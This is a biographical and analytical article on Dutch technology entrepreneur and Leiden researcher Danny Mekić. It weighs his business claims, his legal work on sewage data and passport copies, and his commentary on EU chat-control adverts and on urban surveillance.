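# Danny Mekić, Dutch technology entrepreneur, newspaper commentator and Leiden researcher

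## Internet entrepreneur and business adviser

Danny Mekić (Amsterdam, 1987) is a Dutch technology entrepreneur, business adviser and speaker. Dutch audiences mostly know him as an expert newsrooms call when technology goes wrong. He has also sued X, formerly Twitter, over a restriction it placed on his account without telling him, and he is working on a doctorate in law at Leiden University. When hackers knocked out the freezers of dozens of Belgian supermarkets in November 2026, NPO Radio 1 asked him, as a "tech expert", whether the same could happen to appliances at home (*Hackers leggen koelkasten Belgische supermarkten plat*, 2026).

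Two EU laws and one proposed law recur in his later work. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, governs the use of personal data. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties for online platforms, including toward users whose posts or accounts they restrict. The European Commission proposed the CSAM regulation in 2022 to combat child sexual abuse material. Critics call it "chat control" because it could require services to scan private messages.

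Before any of that, he was in business, and most of the public record of those years comes from Mekić himself. The outline is from *About Danny*, the biography on his website, where he has also reposted, in English, a collection of interviews he gave to newspapers and magazines, many of them between 2010 and 2014. The interviewers largely wrote down what he, his friends and his sister told them. But they wrote at different times and for different readers, so one can check their accounts against each other, and the accounts don't always agree.

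### Het Net and the first company

Mekić started volunteering at Het Net, an early Dutch internet provider that later became part of the telecoms company KPN, when he was twelve, in about 1999. He had already taught himself to program. According to a 2011 profile in *Folia*, the University of Amsterdam magazine, which his website reproduces, he got in by asking the provider's chief executive for an unpaid internship. He told the Netherlands Bar Association for a conference programme that he joined a project team and built websites and online software. In his biography, he says he also helped to build Clubs.nl, which he calls an early predecessor to Facebook and credits with a million users in 2000. Both the user figure and his involvement rest on his own word, and he doesn't specify what he did on the site.

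The volunteering led to paid work. With a friend, Sietse Bakker, he built websites, databases and applications for customers and hosted the sites. In 2002, at fifteen, he registered with the Chamber of Commerce.

Accounts of the company differ. In *For everything I do, I ask myself*, a 2010 interview on his website, Mekić called it a hosting provider that was meant to be "high end" and to know its customers personally. In 2012 he told the national newspaper NRC that he had noticed at fifteen that registering a domain name (a web address) could be a lot easier, and had founded a company to do it. Elsewhere it is described as a programming firm. *Folia*'s account reconciles all three descriptions: the business began by building websites, moved into web space because that was where the orders came from, and became Domeinbalie.nl (roughly "domain desk").

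SCRN, a design studio that worked on Domeinbalie.nl's website and customer control panel from 2014, also gives 2002 as the founding year and ranks the company among the hundred largest Dutch providers of domain registration and hosting. By then the market was nearly saturated and large competitors had far more to spend on marketing, so in 2014 and 2015 Domeinbalie.nl shifted to brokering the sale of domain names that somebody already owned.

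Mekić said in 2010 that his companies had first reached one million euros in revenue the year before, and that he planned to expand into Germany and America. *Folia* reported a staff of ten full-time employees and four freelancers. The figures are consistent, since a hosting firm of that size would need about a million euros in revenue to pay everybody. *Folia* also described a company "that makes millions", which looks exaggerated given these figures. None of this comes from filed accounts, and his current biography doesn't mention the foreign expansion.

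Mekić left school in 2004, in the fifth year of vwo, the six-year track that prepares Dutch pupils for university. He told NRC that he was sixteen and called it "the hardest decision of my life". *Talent*, another interview on his website, gives his age as fifteen, which can't be right if he left in 2004. He explained to NRC that he couldn't combine school with his company, even with employees answering the phone during class hours. In an interview with *Faces*, a student magazine at Tilburg University, also on his website, he described growing boredom, clashes with teachers, and arguments among the teachers about what to do with him. *Het ideale onderwijs is relevant en helpt studenten leren leuk te vinden* (Nix, 2021), an interview for the educational publisher Noordhoff, gives frustration, not the company, as the cause. Business magazines preferred to print that he left because business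 was too good, but both explanations are probably true.

Several smaller ventures followed the first company. In his biography, Mekić lists a software company, a legal consultancy and a service that delivered chocolate for Valentine's Day. According to a December 2014 interview on his website, the Valentine's business, MijnValentijn.nl, sent text messages instead of chocolate. It may have sold both, or switched from one year to the next. He told the same interviewer that he liked to start from scratch and have something good running within a few weeks, and these ventures sound like such projects. When he spoke to a broadcaster's members' magazine in 2011 for *What it says on my business card?*, on his website, he had two companies, the hosting business and a new consultancy.

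### Awards, and what they led to

The consultancy grew out of publicity from three magazines. In 2008 the business magazine *Quote* put him on its list of "hotshots" under forty. In 2009 the weekly *Elsevier* counted him among the fifty greatest talents in the Netherlands, and *Sprout*, a magazine for entrepreneurs now called *MT/Sprout*, named him the most successful young entrepreneur in the country. These dates come from the *Faces* interview, but Avenir, a publication at VU University Amsterdam, puts all three in 2009.

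Speakers' bureaus and interviewers have repeated the *Sprout* title ever since. Quote's *The balance sheet of Danny Mekić*, a short piece from April 2011, is the closest to a confirmation from another publisher. It repeats the title and the year, though it too survives as a repost on his own site. The prize's "most successful" label makes more sense as a compliment to what a 22-year-old had built without a diploma than as a ranking by size, because a company with a million euros in revenue is small.

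Mekić told *Faces* that journalists simply copied names from one another, so a place on one list soon led to a place on the next. He said he had been a complete nobody before the lists, and that afterwards the chief executives of large companies began asking him to look at their websites and online strategy. He said this made him nervous, because he didn't see how someone like him could help them.

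For a while Mekić gave business advice more or less for nothing. Large organisations had thanked him with a bottle of wine or a book token, he recalled in an interview on his website. He also liked to barter. A hotel in Miami Beach gave him a week's stay in return for ideas on marketing to young people, and by 2011 he had acquired a phone and a guitar in the same way. He says he took up law at the University of Amsterdam because he kept running into legal questions and disliked paying lawyers whose work he couldn't check.

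In 2010 Mekić also joined a board that advised the ministers of Economic Affairs and of Education, Culture and Science on encouraging entrepreneurship among school students. Both he and Nix describe him as its youngest member ever, but neither names the board. It may well have been the Adviescommissie Onderwijs Netwerk Ondernemen, an advisory committee on education and enterprise. The state secretary for education appointed that committee's members, in agreement with the ministers of economic affairs and of agriculture, in an order published in the official gazette, the Staatscourant (*Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*, 2010). This identification is an inference based on the year, the subject and the two ministries Mekić mentions, all of which match.

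Two years later he co-founded G500, a political movement of young adults. He told NRC that while working at ministries he had noticed that nobody in their twenties rose above intern. G500 aimed to rejuvenate several established parties at once from within, because he thought a separate youth party would only widen the gap between generations.

### NewTeam

Mekić made his largest claims about the consultancy NewTeam, which he dates to 2011. *Folia* dates the idea to 2010, which agrees with his remark that year that he and other young entrepreneurs were setting up a firm run by people in their twenties. *Quote* called him the owner of NewTeam in April 2011, but the interview with the book tokens places the founding "a year and a half ago", when he was 26, so in the second half of 2011 at the earliest. He probably planned the firm in 2010 and had it working in 2011.

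Mekić objected that ordinary consultancies hired people first and then looked for problems to put them on, which in his view had little to do with what the client needed. He also objected that they made talented young people spend years working their way up under managers who knew less about the internet than they did. His alternative, NewTeam, had about ten people, some of them teenagers and many of them freelancers or entrepreneurs who advised on the side. Each had their own field and did a share of the administration, marketing and project management. A client hired a particular person and dealt with that person throughout. Nobody could bill more than 70 percent of their hours, because the rest was for learning, and Mekić said he often turned work down to avoid repeating the same job ten times in a row.

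Mekić's clients were banks, telecom companies, recruitment agencies, hospitals, universities and ministries. He said in 2014 that they usually asked how to reinvent themselves. His usual diagnosis was that they wouldn't give up revenue now for a larger market share later.

The number of clients is harder to establish. Mekić told *Faces*, at 25, that NewTeam worked for 30 of the 100 largest companies in the Netherlands. A year later, *Avenir* reported that he worked in the boardrooms of 40 of the 100 largest *organisations*. His biography now says "40 of the largest organizations", without mentioning the top 100. He explains in *Innovations*, on his website, that his method takes at most two days a month at the client's premises. Forty clients would therefore need at most 80 days a month, while a team of ten billing 70 percent of about 20 working days each would have 140. The claim is therefore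 possible, provided that "working for" an organisation can mean as little as giving an occasional workshop.

The same page lists what he did for whom, and the list calls for some caution. Its sixteen entries include the airline KLM, the staffing company Randstad, the asset manager Robeco, the Haaglanden police, several hospitals and the judiciary, with no dates, contracts or indication of how much of the result was his. He writes that he helped the bank ING to "permanently ward off" DDoS attacks, which knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic, although no defence against them is permanent. He puts the number of users of Exact Online, the accounting software he helped to develop, at nearly 300,000 companies in one paragraph and over 300,000 people in another.

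Some of the work also predates NewTeam. He lists internet connections for the Eurovision Song Contest in Estonia, Latvia, Turkey, Ukraine, Greece and Finland, the host countries from 2002 to 2007, when he was between fifteen and twenty. The Utrecht Law Society describes his role at Eurovision more modestly, and more believably, as photographer and programmer.

Mekić advised the FIOD, the Dutch fiscal investigation service, on digital tracking and investigation techniques, "with proper regard for privacy", as he puts it. He later wrote a great deal against surveillance.

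*Danny Mekić is after sustainable innovations*, a December 2013 interview on his website, describes his research for Rabobank International into how technology could help against world hunger. He wanted a solution that would last thirty to fifty years, and looked at both raising production and shortening the distance between grower and buyer. A year later he was developing an international platform where farmers could find and help each other, on the theory that the world could feed itself if every farmer worked as effectively as Dutch farmers.

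Mekić also sometimes advised clients against using technology. Amsterdam was then planning to install cameras to keep mopeds out of the tunnel under the Rijksmuseum, at an estimated €150,000 a year. Mekić said he would instead hire five people to hand out tickets. He conceded that they would miss some mopeds, but said they could also help tourists and make the street feel safer, and that the city would need fewer IT staff, who were scarce.

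### Speaker and adviser

By his own account, Mekić has lectured and chaired events since 2008, and his speaking is hard to separate from his consultancy. Companies invited him to strategy sessions and awaydays, and what he saw there gave him the idea for NewTeam, whose method included lectures for the client's staff. He has spoken to the bar about how IT would change the courts and to teachers about digital education. An early profile, Speakers Academy's *Danny Mekic*, still describes him as a "young entrepreneur" with an internet company of ten. Showbird's booking page, *Danny Mekić as chairman of the day*, offers him as a moderator from €7,250 before VAT.

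*Quote* announced in 2011 that Mekić's book *Entrepreneur in a Week* would appear shortly. When *Faces* spoke to him at 25, he was still writing it and said he would probably tell readers in the first sentence that the title was impossible.

By 2026 artificial intelligence had become a leading topic of Danny Mekić's talks. His website's home page offers six keynotes, on subjects including AI and work, failed digital transformations, privacy and the geopolitics of technology. According to the blurb for one, people who rely on AI lose their skills and feed it worse material, which makes its output worse too. The software company ServiceNow lists him as a speaker at its 2026 summit in Amsterdam, under the job title "Technology and Innovation Expert".

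Both pages describe him as an adviser to leaders of "Fortune 500" organisations. The Fortune 500 ranks American companies, but nearly all the clients he names in *Innovations* are Dutch. The phrase may refer to *Fortune*'s separate global list, which has included ING. His biography still describes NewTeam in the present tense, while on the home page he sells keynotes, consulting and media appearances under his own name.

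## Legal training and research at Leiden

Mekić had no school diploma, but Dutch universities can admit people without one through an entrance exam, the *colloquium doctum*. According to the biography on his website, he passed it in 2007 and went on to study law at the University of Amsterdam, where he also chaired the law faculty's student council.

He told the Netherlands Bar Association that he had also taken courses in communication science and psychology, worked as a teaching assistant at the law faculty and trained as a peer mediator in Haarlem. He also worked part-time as a paralegal at the law firm SOLV, where he specialised in information law, which covers privacy, copyright and the internet. He gave no dates for any of this. Law suited him ("I never realised before how much of a jurist I am"), but he complained that teachers who ask whether there are any questions really want to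 know whether the students can fill in the exam.

### Degrees and a thesis prize

In his biography, Mekić lists degrees in law, management science, culture studies and business administration, but doesn't say where or when he earned them. According to the author's note to his English essay on wastewater, he studied law cum laude. His Leiden profile page gives his titles as "mr. drs.", and "mr." is a title for law graduates, so at least the law degree has a source other than Mekić himself.

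He wrote at least one master's thesis at the Open University, the Dutch distance-learning university. It earned him second place in the Dutch Data Protection Authority's thesis award, shared with Joosje van Riel of VU Amsterdam. His Leiden profile links to Leiden University's *eLaw master's student wins thesis award from Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2024). The student in that headline is Aylin Alexa Zainea, who wrote her thesis at eLaw, Leiden's Center for Law and Digital Technologies.

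The Data Protection Authority, which enforces the GDPR in the Netherlands, held the competition for the first time that year, on the theme of supervising algorithms. Its announcement, *Aylin Alexa Zainea wins first-ever AP Thesis Award*, gives the title of Mekić's thesis as *Trust in and acceptance of high-risk decisions made by humans and algorithms*. He studied how automated decisions affect the people who face them, and how far those people trust them. Zainea received €2,000 and the runners-up €1,000 each. The authority's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, sat on the jury that awarded the prizes on 29 January 2024. In February, Mekić argued in print that the authority's website misstated the law.

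### The doctorate

Mekić is an external PhD candidate (*buitenpromovendus*) at Leiden, which means he is writing a doctoral thesis without holding a research job at the university. Leiden supervises him jointly with Eindhoven University of Technology, where he was a guest researcher in the Technology, Innovation and Society group in early 2024.

Leiden lists his research title as "Human dignity, the fundamental right to privacy and digital technologies". In a footnote to his 2024 article on identity documents, Mekić described the subject a little more precisely, as the right to human dignity in relation to the "aggregative impact" of digital technologies on privacy and data protection. "Aggregative" suggests that he is interested in the combined effect of separate intrusions, including ones that seem tolerable on their own.

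He doesn't appear to have defended his thesis. His Leiden profile, which is recent enough to mention his return to court against X, still lists him as a PhD candidate, as does the CPDP privacy conference's page on him. His own biography also describes the PhD as ongoing.

Mekić, a business adviser, doesn't say in his biography or in the Bar Association interview why he turned to digital rights. His paralegal job shows that he knew the field well before he published in it, but it doesn't explain his motive. He does give reasons for individual pieces of writing, and they are usually narrow. For example, he wrote the article on identity documents because the official guidance contradicted itself.

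### Sewage

The earliest article on Leiden's list of his publications appeared in 2022 in the *Nederlands Juristenblad*, a general law journal. Its title warns that "data creep" and the GDPR are lying in wait for sewage research. Data creep is the gradual use of data for purposes other than the one it was gathered for.

Mekić's English essay is on the same subject. Dutch researchers have tested wastewater for more than twenty years, for poliovirus, antibiotic-resistant bacteria and drug residues among other things, and since 2020 for the coronavirus. The success of the coronavirus testing led to more frequent testing at more sites. RIVM, the national public health institute, was also planning to look for signs of stress, lifestyle and non-communicable diseases such as diabetes and some cancers. The researchers maintained that nobody could trace their measurements to individuals. Mekić replies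 that this depends on how they measure, and that they can no longer take anonymity for granted as the scope, scale, frequency and techniques of the research expand. The GDPR covers only information about identifiable people, so he proposes factors for estimating when sewage data falls under it.

RIVM has a fairly strong case for the programme as it runs now. Hetebrij and Roex (2024), in a presentation on the institute's sewage monitoring, list "few privacy issues" among its advantages and put the smallest group at about 1,000 people. RIVM samples every treatment plant at least once a week and pools the water over 24 hours. It's hard to see how anyone could identify a person from that. It would be easier with a sample from the drain of a single apartment block, and Mekić's argument has force only if testing moves in that direction.

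He has better evidence for the drift of purposes. Jansen, van Leeuwen and ter Laak (2023) wrote in *De rol van waterschappen bij rioolwateronderzoek* that sewage contains relevant information about public health and public safety, and asked how to use it more systematically. They saw an important role for the water boards, whose original job was to regulate water levels and prevent floods. Public safety is a very different purpose from tracking poliovirus, even if nobody is named.

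### Copies of passports

In his most thorough legal article, *Het opslaan van kopieën van legitimatiebewijzen, foto's en video's van cliënten* (2024), published in the journal *Privacy & Informatie*, Mekić examines whether the Wwft, the Dutch law against money laundering and terrorist financing, obliges institutions to keep copies of their customers' identity documents. The law applies to banks, but also to accountants, notaries, estate agents and casinos, so nearly everyone in the country deals with it at some point.

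The argument depends on a distinction between two duties. Under Article 11 of the Wwft, an institution must *verify* who the customer is, for instance by looking at a passport. Under Article 33, it must then *record* what it found and keep the record until five years after the relationship ends. Mekić calls the recording duty the "reconstruction duty". An institution can check a passport thoroughly and still write down only the name, date of birth, address and the document's details.

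Officials had described the second duty inconsistently. According to the central government's website, keeping a copy was "not required". The central bank said institutions "can" keep one, and the finance ministry said they "may". The Data Protection Authority had also said "may", until it launched a new website in mid-2023 that described the copy as compulsory. The European Banking Authority went furthest and wanted institutions to keep audio and video recordings of automated identity checks.

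Mekić bases his answer mostly on the history of the text. The Wwft's predecessor didn't provide for copies, though banks made them anyway. In 2008 the legislature allowed a copy as an "efficient" alternative to writing the details down, and joined the two options with "or". In 2018 it added "at least" before the list, which could mean that institutions should keep more. But the minister explained that the change concerned complicated ownership structures, and that nothing changed for ordinary customers. He concludes that the Wwft permits but doesn't require a copy, and that it gives no basis for storing selfies or videos.

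He also argues that even the permitted copy is often unlawful, because European fundamental rights law requires the least intrusive effective means. Criminals can do more with a copied passport than with a typed document number, and deepfakes make this worse. Computers have also removed the inconvenience that justified copying in 2008. He therefore thinks an institution should record the individual details instead wherever that is workable. If it has to copy, it should black out the photo, the signature and the citizen service number. Mekić adds that if "at least" did cover photos and videos, the provision would be too vague to justify so large an intrusion. In a footnote close to the subject of his thesis, he writes that if every institution stores pictures and recordings of its customers, a scattered audiovisual database of almost the whole population builds up over time.

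The article has two weak spots. Mekić concludes that hundreds of thousands of residents a year fall victim to fraud with a copy of their identity document, but his own figures imply fewer than 60,000. In 2022, one in a hundred residents aged fifteen or over, about 150,000 people, suffered identity fraud of *any* kind, and copies featured in 38 percent of reported cases. He also writes that the courts have settled on his reading, citing two district court judgments. Privacy First (2024), a paper from a Dutch privacy group that devotes a section to his article, lists contrary rulings from district courts in Gelderland and Amsterdam and from Kifid, the complaints body for financial services.

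### The credit card case

The Amsterdam ruling on that list concerned International Card Services (ICS), a credit card company owned by the bank ABN AMRO. The customer appealed, and Mekić (2024) discussed the appeal court's judgment in *Wwft en de Avg*, written for the journal *Computerrecht*. That year he also annotated a Kifid decision on selfie videos at LeasePlan Bank.

In May 2021 ICS asked a man who had held one of its business cards since 2015 to identify himself again through an app. He had to photograph his identity document, unmarked, and take a selfie. ICS would watermark the photo of the document and keep both pictures while he remained a customer and for seven years afterwards. He refused. The Data Protection Authority said on its website that people could always write across a copy to protect themselves against fraud, and he wanted to supply a copy marked that way. ICS offered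 to send somebody to his home with the same scanning software or to accept a notary's deed. He turned down both and offered to show his document in person if ICS would then store his marked copy. ICS threatened to block the card.

He first won by default because ICS hadn't appeared. ICS contested that judgment and won, and on 30 April 2024 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal agreed with ICS. The court reasoned that the Wwft prescribes a result and leaves the method to the institution, and that nobody has a right to an identity check in person. ICS had said that its scanner caught good forgeries better than trained staff could, and the customer hadn't seriously disputed this. In the court's view, a company with so many customers also had a legitimate interest in a uniform procedure.

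The court read Article 33 to mean that ICS *must* keep a copy. By making the copy during the scan, ICS could be sure that the copy showed the document it had checked. If the customer supplied the copy, an employee would have to compare it with the scanned document by hand and could make mistakes. The customer could check the watermark by using his right of access under Article 15 GDPR to see the data ICS held on him.

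Mekić agrees with ICS that writing across a document's security features makes it harder to verify. But he objects that the parties and the court failed to separate the duty to verify from the duty to store. ICS may scan a passport to check whether it is genuine, but that doesn't mean it may keep the scan. Financial institutions already have to store customers' details separately for tax reporting, so in his view they can't argue that keeping a copy is the only practical option. He thinks the customer might have won by focusing more on the storage duty.

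The customer argued on appeal that Article 33 didn't require a copy, but he had also asked the court to let him mark the copy that ICS would store, which more or less conceded that ICS would store one. ICS's position was also weak because, as Mekić points out, it would accept a notary's deed instead of a copy. If ICS can do that for some customers, it doesn't strictly need copies of everyone's passport.

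### The case for strict checks

The best argument for keeping a copy of an identity document is that it is evidence that an employee saw the original. Anybody can type a name and a passport number into a database, and years later neither a supervisor nor a detective can tell from the entry whether an employee ever saw the passport. Mekić replies that an institution reporting an unusual transaction has to supply only the type and number of the document, never a copy. His reply covers reports to the authorities, but not an institution that has to show its supervisor that it did its work.

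Institutions also have reason to fear doing too little. In *Boete wegens overtreding van art. 8 Wwft*, Affourtit (2026) discusses a tax adviser who missed the money-laundering risk in a client with more than forty cash payments of at least €10,000 in two years. The supervisor first fined the adviser €265,000, then cut the fine to €18,900 after an objection, and an appeals tribunal reduced it to €2,500. A compliance officer who reads about the first fine will probably keep passport copies, even though the case wasn't about them.

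Kifid had accepted strict checks well before the ICS appeal. In *Uitspraak Geschillencommissie Financiële Dienstverlening nr. 2021-0879* (2021), it rejected a complaint against the online broker DeGiro, which had demanded a passport copy with a readable photo and machine-readable zone.

The question has since reached the Dutch Supreme Court, in a case that Bökkerink (2026) discusses in *Jurisprudentie Onderneming & Recht*. The court's Advocate-General, who advises it before it rules, examined the legislative history, as Mekić had, but concluded the opposite, that Article 33 *obliges* institutions to keep a copy when it is read in line with the European directive behind it. The Supreme Court didn't follow him. It found that the text allows more than one interpretation and announced that it intended to put questions to the EU Court of Justice. One is whether a passport photo counts as specially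 protected data under the GDPR. If it does, institutions would have much less room to store it.

The reading that Mekić presented as settled in 2024 is an open question, and the opposite reading is no more certain. New EU rules will replace the Wwft from 10 July 2027 and let institutions keep a reference to the information instead of a copy. Institutions will still choose between the two, but the GDPR bars them from processing more data than they need.

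## Newspaper columns and broadcast commentary

Mekić wrote his articles on passport copies for lawyers, but he has made similar arguments to the general public in national newspapers. His Leiden profile lists six opinion pieces in de Volkskrant, two in Trouw and one in NRC, all published between March 2023 and March 2024.

Four of the nine are columns from January 2024. De Volkskrant invites a guest columnist every month to write for its website on Sundays, and Mekić was that month's columnist, according to Leiden University's *Danny Mekić guest columnist for de Volkskrant*.

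On his website, Mekić says he writes regularly for newspapers including de Volkskrant, NRC and the *Financial Times*. Leiden University lists one piece from NRC, dated 20 March 2024, and nothing from the *Financial Times*. University lists can be out of date, but his home page still has the NRC piece at the top of his latest articles, next to much more recent television appearances. There is no sign of a regular NRC column, so "occasional contributor" would be more accurate.

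### The Commission's adverts

His most consequential article appeared in de Volkskrant on 13 October 2023. In the headline he accused the European Commission of misleading citizens with a disinformation campaign and illegal adverts.

The adverts promoted the proposed CSAM regulation. The Commission's draft allowed national authorities to order scanning, including scanning of encrypted messages and scanning for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online with the aim of abuse. The Commission needed the support of EU governments in the Council, but on 14 September 2023 it emerged that too few agreed.

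The next day the Commission began a paid campaign on X, Mekić reported in *Undermining Democracy*, the English version of the article. The campaign ran in the Netherlands, Sweden, Belgium, Finland, Slovenia, Portugal and the Czech Republic. According to leaked minutes, these countries didn't want to vote for the proposal as it stood. The adverts, which combined pictures of young girls and sinister-looking men with ominous music, drew more than four million views.

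One advert told Dutch users that 95 percent of Dutch people considered detecting abuse material more important than online privacy, according to Jones (2023) in *EU Commission faces complaint over microtargeted adverts on child sexual abuse bill*. Mekić objected that the survey behind the campaign had presented only the benefits of the law, and cited polls by YouGov and Novus that found almost no support for it. But by his own description those polls "highlighted the drawbacks", so they were slanted too, and the surveys mostly show how much the answer depends on the wording.

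His evidence on the targeting was much better. X published files listing the criteria that advertisers had chosen, and Mekić read the ones for this campaign. Advertisers could name keywords, and X would use people's searches and posts to work out who was interested in them. The Commission had used this function to exclude people interested in Julian Assange, which Mekić took as a sign that they cared about privacy. It also excluded people interested in "brexit", "nexit", Viktor Orbán, Nigel Farage, the German party AfD and, for reasons he couldn't explain, Christianity. X's algorithm then looked among everybody else for users likely to respond well, and Mekić called the result an echo chamber.

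By 14 November X seemed to have removed the files, but copies were available on GitHub, a code-sharing site. X had meanwhile restricted Mekić's account, which led to his lawsuits.

Two days later noyb, the Vienna privacy organisation led by Max Schrems, filed a complaint with the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. noyb's list of excluded keywords overlapped with Mekić's and added Marine Le Pen, Giorgia Meloni and the Spanish party Vox, among others. A Commission spokesperson told Jones that the Commission was reviewing the campaign thoroughly and regularly updated its guidance to its social media managers.

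The Supervisor took thirteen months to reach a decision, which noyb's case page, *C073-01 European Commission*, dates to 13 December 2024. The Supervisor found that the Commission had processed sensitive data about political views without a legal basis. Although X had done the sorting, the Commission was a "controller", meaning it was legally responsible for the processing. noyb argues that the only reason to exclude the keyword "brexit" is to filter out people who sympathise with Brexit, so the keyword stands in for a political opinion. An institution may use such data only under narrow conditions, such as explicit consent, which nobody had given.

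The Supervisor reprimanded the Commission but did not fine it, because the Commission had already stopped. A spokesperson said the Commission took note of the decision and would assess it, according to Brussels Signal's *EC illegally targeted adverts at citizens using sensitive personal data, watchdog finds* (2024).

Mekić was right about the main point, though he named the wrong law. He accused the Commission of breaking the GDPR, but EU institutions fall under a separate regulation with very similar rules. He also cited the DSA's ban on adverts that use sensitive data. That ban applies to platforms, so this accusation concerned X, and noyb filed a separate complaint against X with the Dutch Data Protection Authority. The Supervisor reprimanded the Commission for the targeting, which doesn't settle whether Mekić's headline was also right to call the campaign disinformation.

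### The scanning proposal since 2023

Mekić wrote that a government without enough support for a law should withdraw or amend it, and the EU has been amending its "Chat Control" proposal ever since. According to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, the European Parliament rejected scanning encrypted messages, and after years of negotiation the governments did too. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate*, relays a campaign site's report that the governments' new position of 26 November 2025 also dropped the explicit obligation to scan all private messages.

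Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo voluntarily scan messages under a temporary exemption, which lapsed on 3 April 2026. On 9 July, most of the members of Parliament who voted opposed renewing it. Blocking the renewal required at least 360 votes, however, and the opponents fell short, according to B.T.'s *EU forlænger ordning med scanning af beskeder for overgrebsmateriale* (2026). EU governments approved the renewal two weeks later. The renewed exemption runs until 3 April 2028 and doesn't cover end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and the recipient can read.

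The permanent law is still under negotiation. The sixth round of talks between Parliament, Council and Commission, in late September 2026, ended without agreement on private chats, as Rudl reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026). The Council and the Commission want to make voluntary scanning permanent. At least nine governments want it to cover new images and grooming as well as images already known to the authorities, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community. Parliament wants to limit searches to particular users and known images, and to require a judge's approval.

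Ireland, which chairs the Council, considered bypassing Parliament's negotiators and approaching the leaders of the political groups, though it denied having contacted them. It also proposed deleting the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that companies could then check messages on people's phones before encryption (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). Nearly 600 security and privacy scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning (Breyer, 2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*). Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, campaigns against the law. On 2 December, Parliament and the Council still disagreed on important points, and the last round of negotiations was planned for 8 December.

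Supporters of scanning have a better case than Mekić acknowledged in 2023. He wrote that artificial intelligence can't accurately detect crimes and would report millions of innocent people. That is a serious objection to searching for new images or grooming, where software has to interpret the content, but a much weaker one to matching files against a list of known images. The child protection organisation IWF calls that technique effective, already in use and compatible with privacy. Several children's organisations called it irresponsible to let the exemption lapse.

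The evidence that the scanning justifies the loss of privacy is poor. According to the German group Digitale Gesellschaft, the Commission did not clearly establish in its own assessment whether mass scanning is proportionate. The Commission should be able to establish this after several years of voluntary scanning.

### Registers, cameras and staff

In his January columns, Mekić turned to surveillance closer to home. The first was about supermarkets, which had introduced self-scanning checkouts, seen shoplifting rise and begun exploring "AI surveillance" to deter it. He pointed out that they could also bring back staffed checkouts. He argued that they didn't because self-scanning saved them more in wages than they lost to theft, which made shoplifting part of a profitable business model.

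It's a good argument, but it also shows why supermarkets won't take his advice. If he is right about the costs, hiring the cashiers back would reduce theft but still lose money. His complaint is about fairness, because the supermarket keeps the savings while its customers, nearly all of them honest, put up with the cameras. A retailer could answer that many customers like scanning their own shopping, and that honest customers pay for theft through higher prices.

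Two weeks later, Mekić widened the argument, writing that digital systems change how people treat each other as well as doing the task people buy them for. A system that treats everybody as a possible cheat feeds distrust, he argued, which leads to worse cooperation, more conflict and more antisocial behaviour. His headline proposed dismantling such systems before discussing how to restore trust.

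The last column, *‘Nie wieder’ also means*, published on 28 January, is the most forceful. Mekić recalls that Amsterdam's population register held the details of 70,000 Jews when the Germans occupied the city. On 27 March 1943, a resistance group dressed as policemen set fire to the building that housed the register, and the fire brigade took its time putting the fire out. He concludes that "Nie wieder", German for "never again", should also mean never again keeping registers that can do such harm in the wrong hands. He adds that the same attack would hardly be possible now, because cameras with facial recognition would identify the false policemen and the register would not be on paper.

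The example shows that a register can later be used for purposes its makers never intended, but it is less useful for deciding which registers to keep. A country can't run elections, schools or pensions without knowing who lives there, and Mekić himself asks for "manageable and meaningful" databases, not for their abolition. The Amsterdam files were so dangerous because they identified Jews, which is a strong reason not to record religion or ethnicity unless there is no alternative. It is a weaker reason to worry about, for example, a municipal car that scans number plates to check parking payments, unless the city keeps the scans.

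His evidence that the newer systems don't work is thin. He says that cameras lack convincing scientific support, that serious crime is at a record low, and, citing the law professor Geoffrey Stone, that American intelligence services never prevented an attack with the data they collected for years. But intelligence services looking for terrorists have a different job from a shop looking for thieves or a city handing out parking fines, so a failure in one is weak evidence about the others.

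Mekić wants more police officers instead of more cameras, and more municipal enforcement officers instead of more scanning cars. He gives no figures for what this would cost or achieve. The closest he has come is his old proposal to use five people at the Rijksmuseum tunnel. The camera budget there would allow €30,000 a year for each of them, which is very little for an enforcement officer, and five people working ordinary weeks can barely keep one person on duty around the clock. Staff can do things that a camera can't, such as helping somebody who has fallen, but they can replace cameras only where a city or shop is willing to spend more or accept less surveillance.

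### Slowing down e-bikes

In March 2024 Amsterdam demonstrated a system that could slow electric bicycles remotely in busy places. Melanie van der Horst, the alderman for transport, had called it a welcome tool for making the city safer. In *Amsterdam municipal plan for total control over private vehicles does not fit*, the English text of his NRC piece, Mekić argued that a free society shouldn't let the government control people's vehicles from a distance and that the system wouldn't work.

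Mekić feared that once vehicles drive themselves, a city could control not only their speed but also where people may go, by which route and how often. When he asked the alderman about the ethics, she replied on LinkedIn that she was "not at all at the point yet" of finding the technology good or bad. He took this as a sign that Amsterdam was paying for the technology first and leaving the ethical questions for later.

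Mekić was probably too quick to call the e-bike speed system a plan for "total control". It was still experimental, according to newmobility.news' *Amsterdam considers remote-controlled speed-reducing system for e-bikes* (2024). Paul Timmer, an engineer at the Townmaking Institute, the non-profit developing it, told The Next Web (2024) that he wanted to make cyclists aware of hazards, not police them. In his research, a warning alone did a lot to discourage speeding.

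Mekić's practical objection is stronger. He predicted that anyone who can tune up a fatbike, an e-bike with thick tyres, would switch off the city's system just as easily, and that only people who already followed the rules would ride at 15 kilometres per hour. Alderman Van der Horst supplied some evidence for this when she claimed that half of Amsterdam's e-bikes already broke the legal limit of 25 because their owners had modified them. Those owners would know how to remove the city's limiter too, so it won't slow down the riders who worry her most.

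Mekić blamed the city for much of the danger, saying it had pushed more people onto bicycles by adding homes while discouraging cars. Some of his other points were careless. He described electric cargo bikes as five times as wide as an ordinary bicycle and therefore five times as likely to hit somebody, but a bike that wide would be about three metres across. He cited figures showing that half of the city's traffic victims in 2022 were cyclists and a tenth of those were on e-bikes, so e-bike riders made up about one in twenty of all victims. That is a modest number for a dispute about who controls the bicycles, although it doesn't include the people e-bike riders hit.

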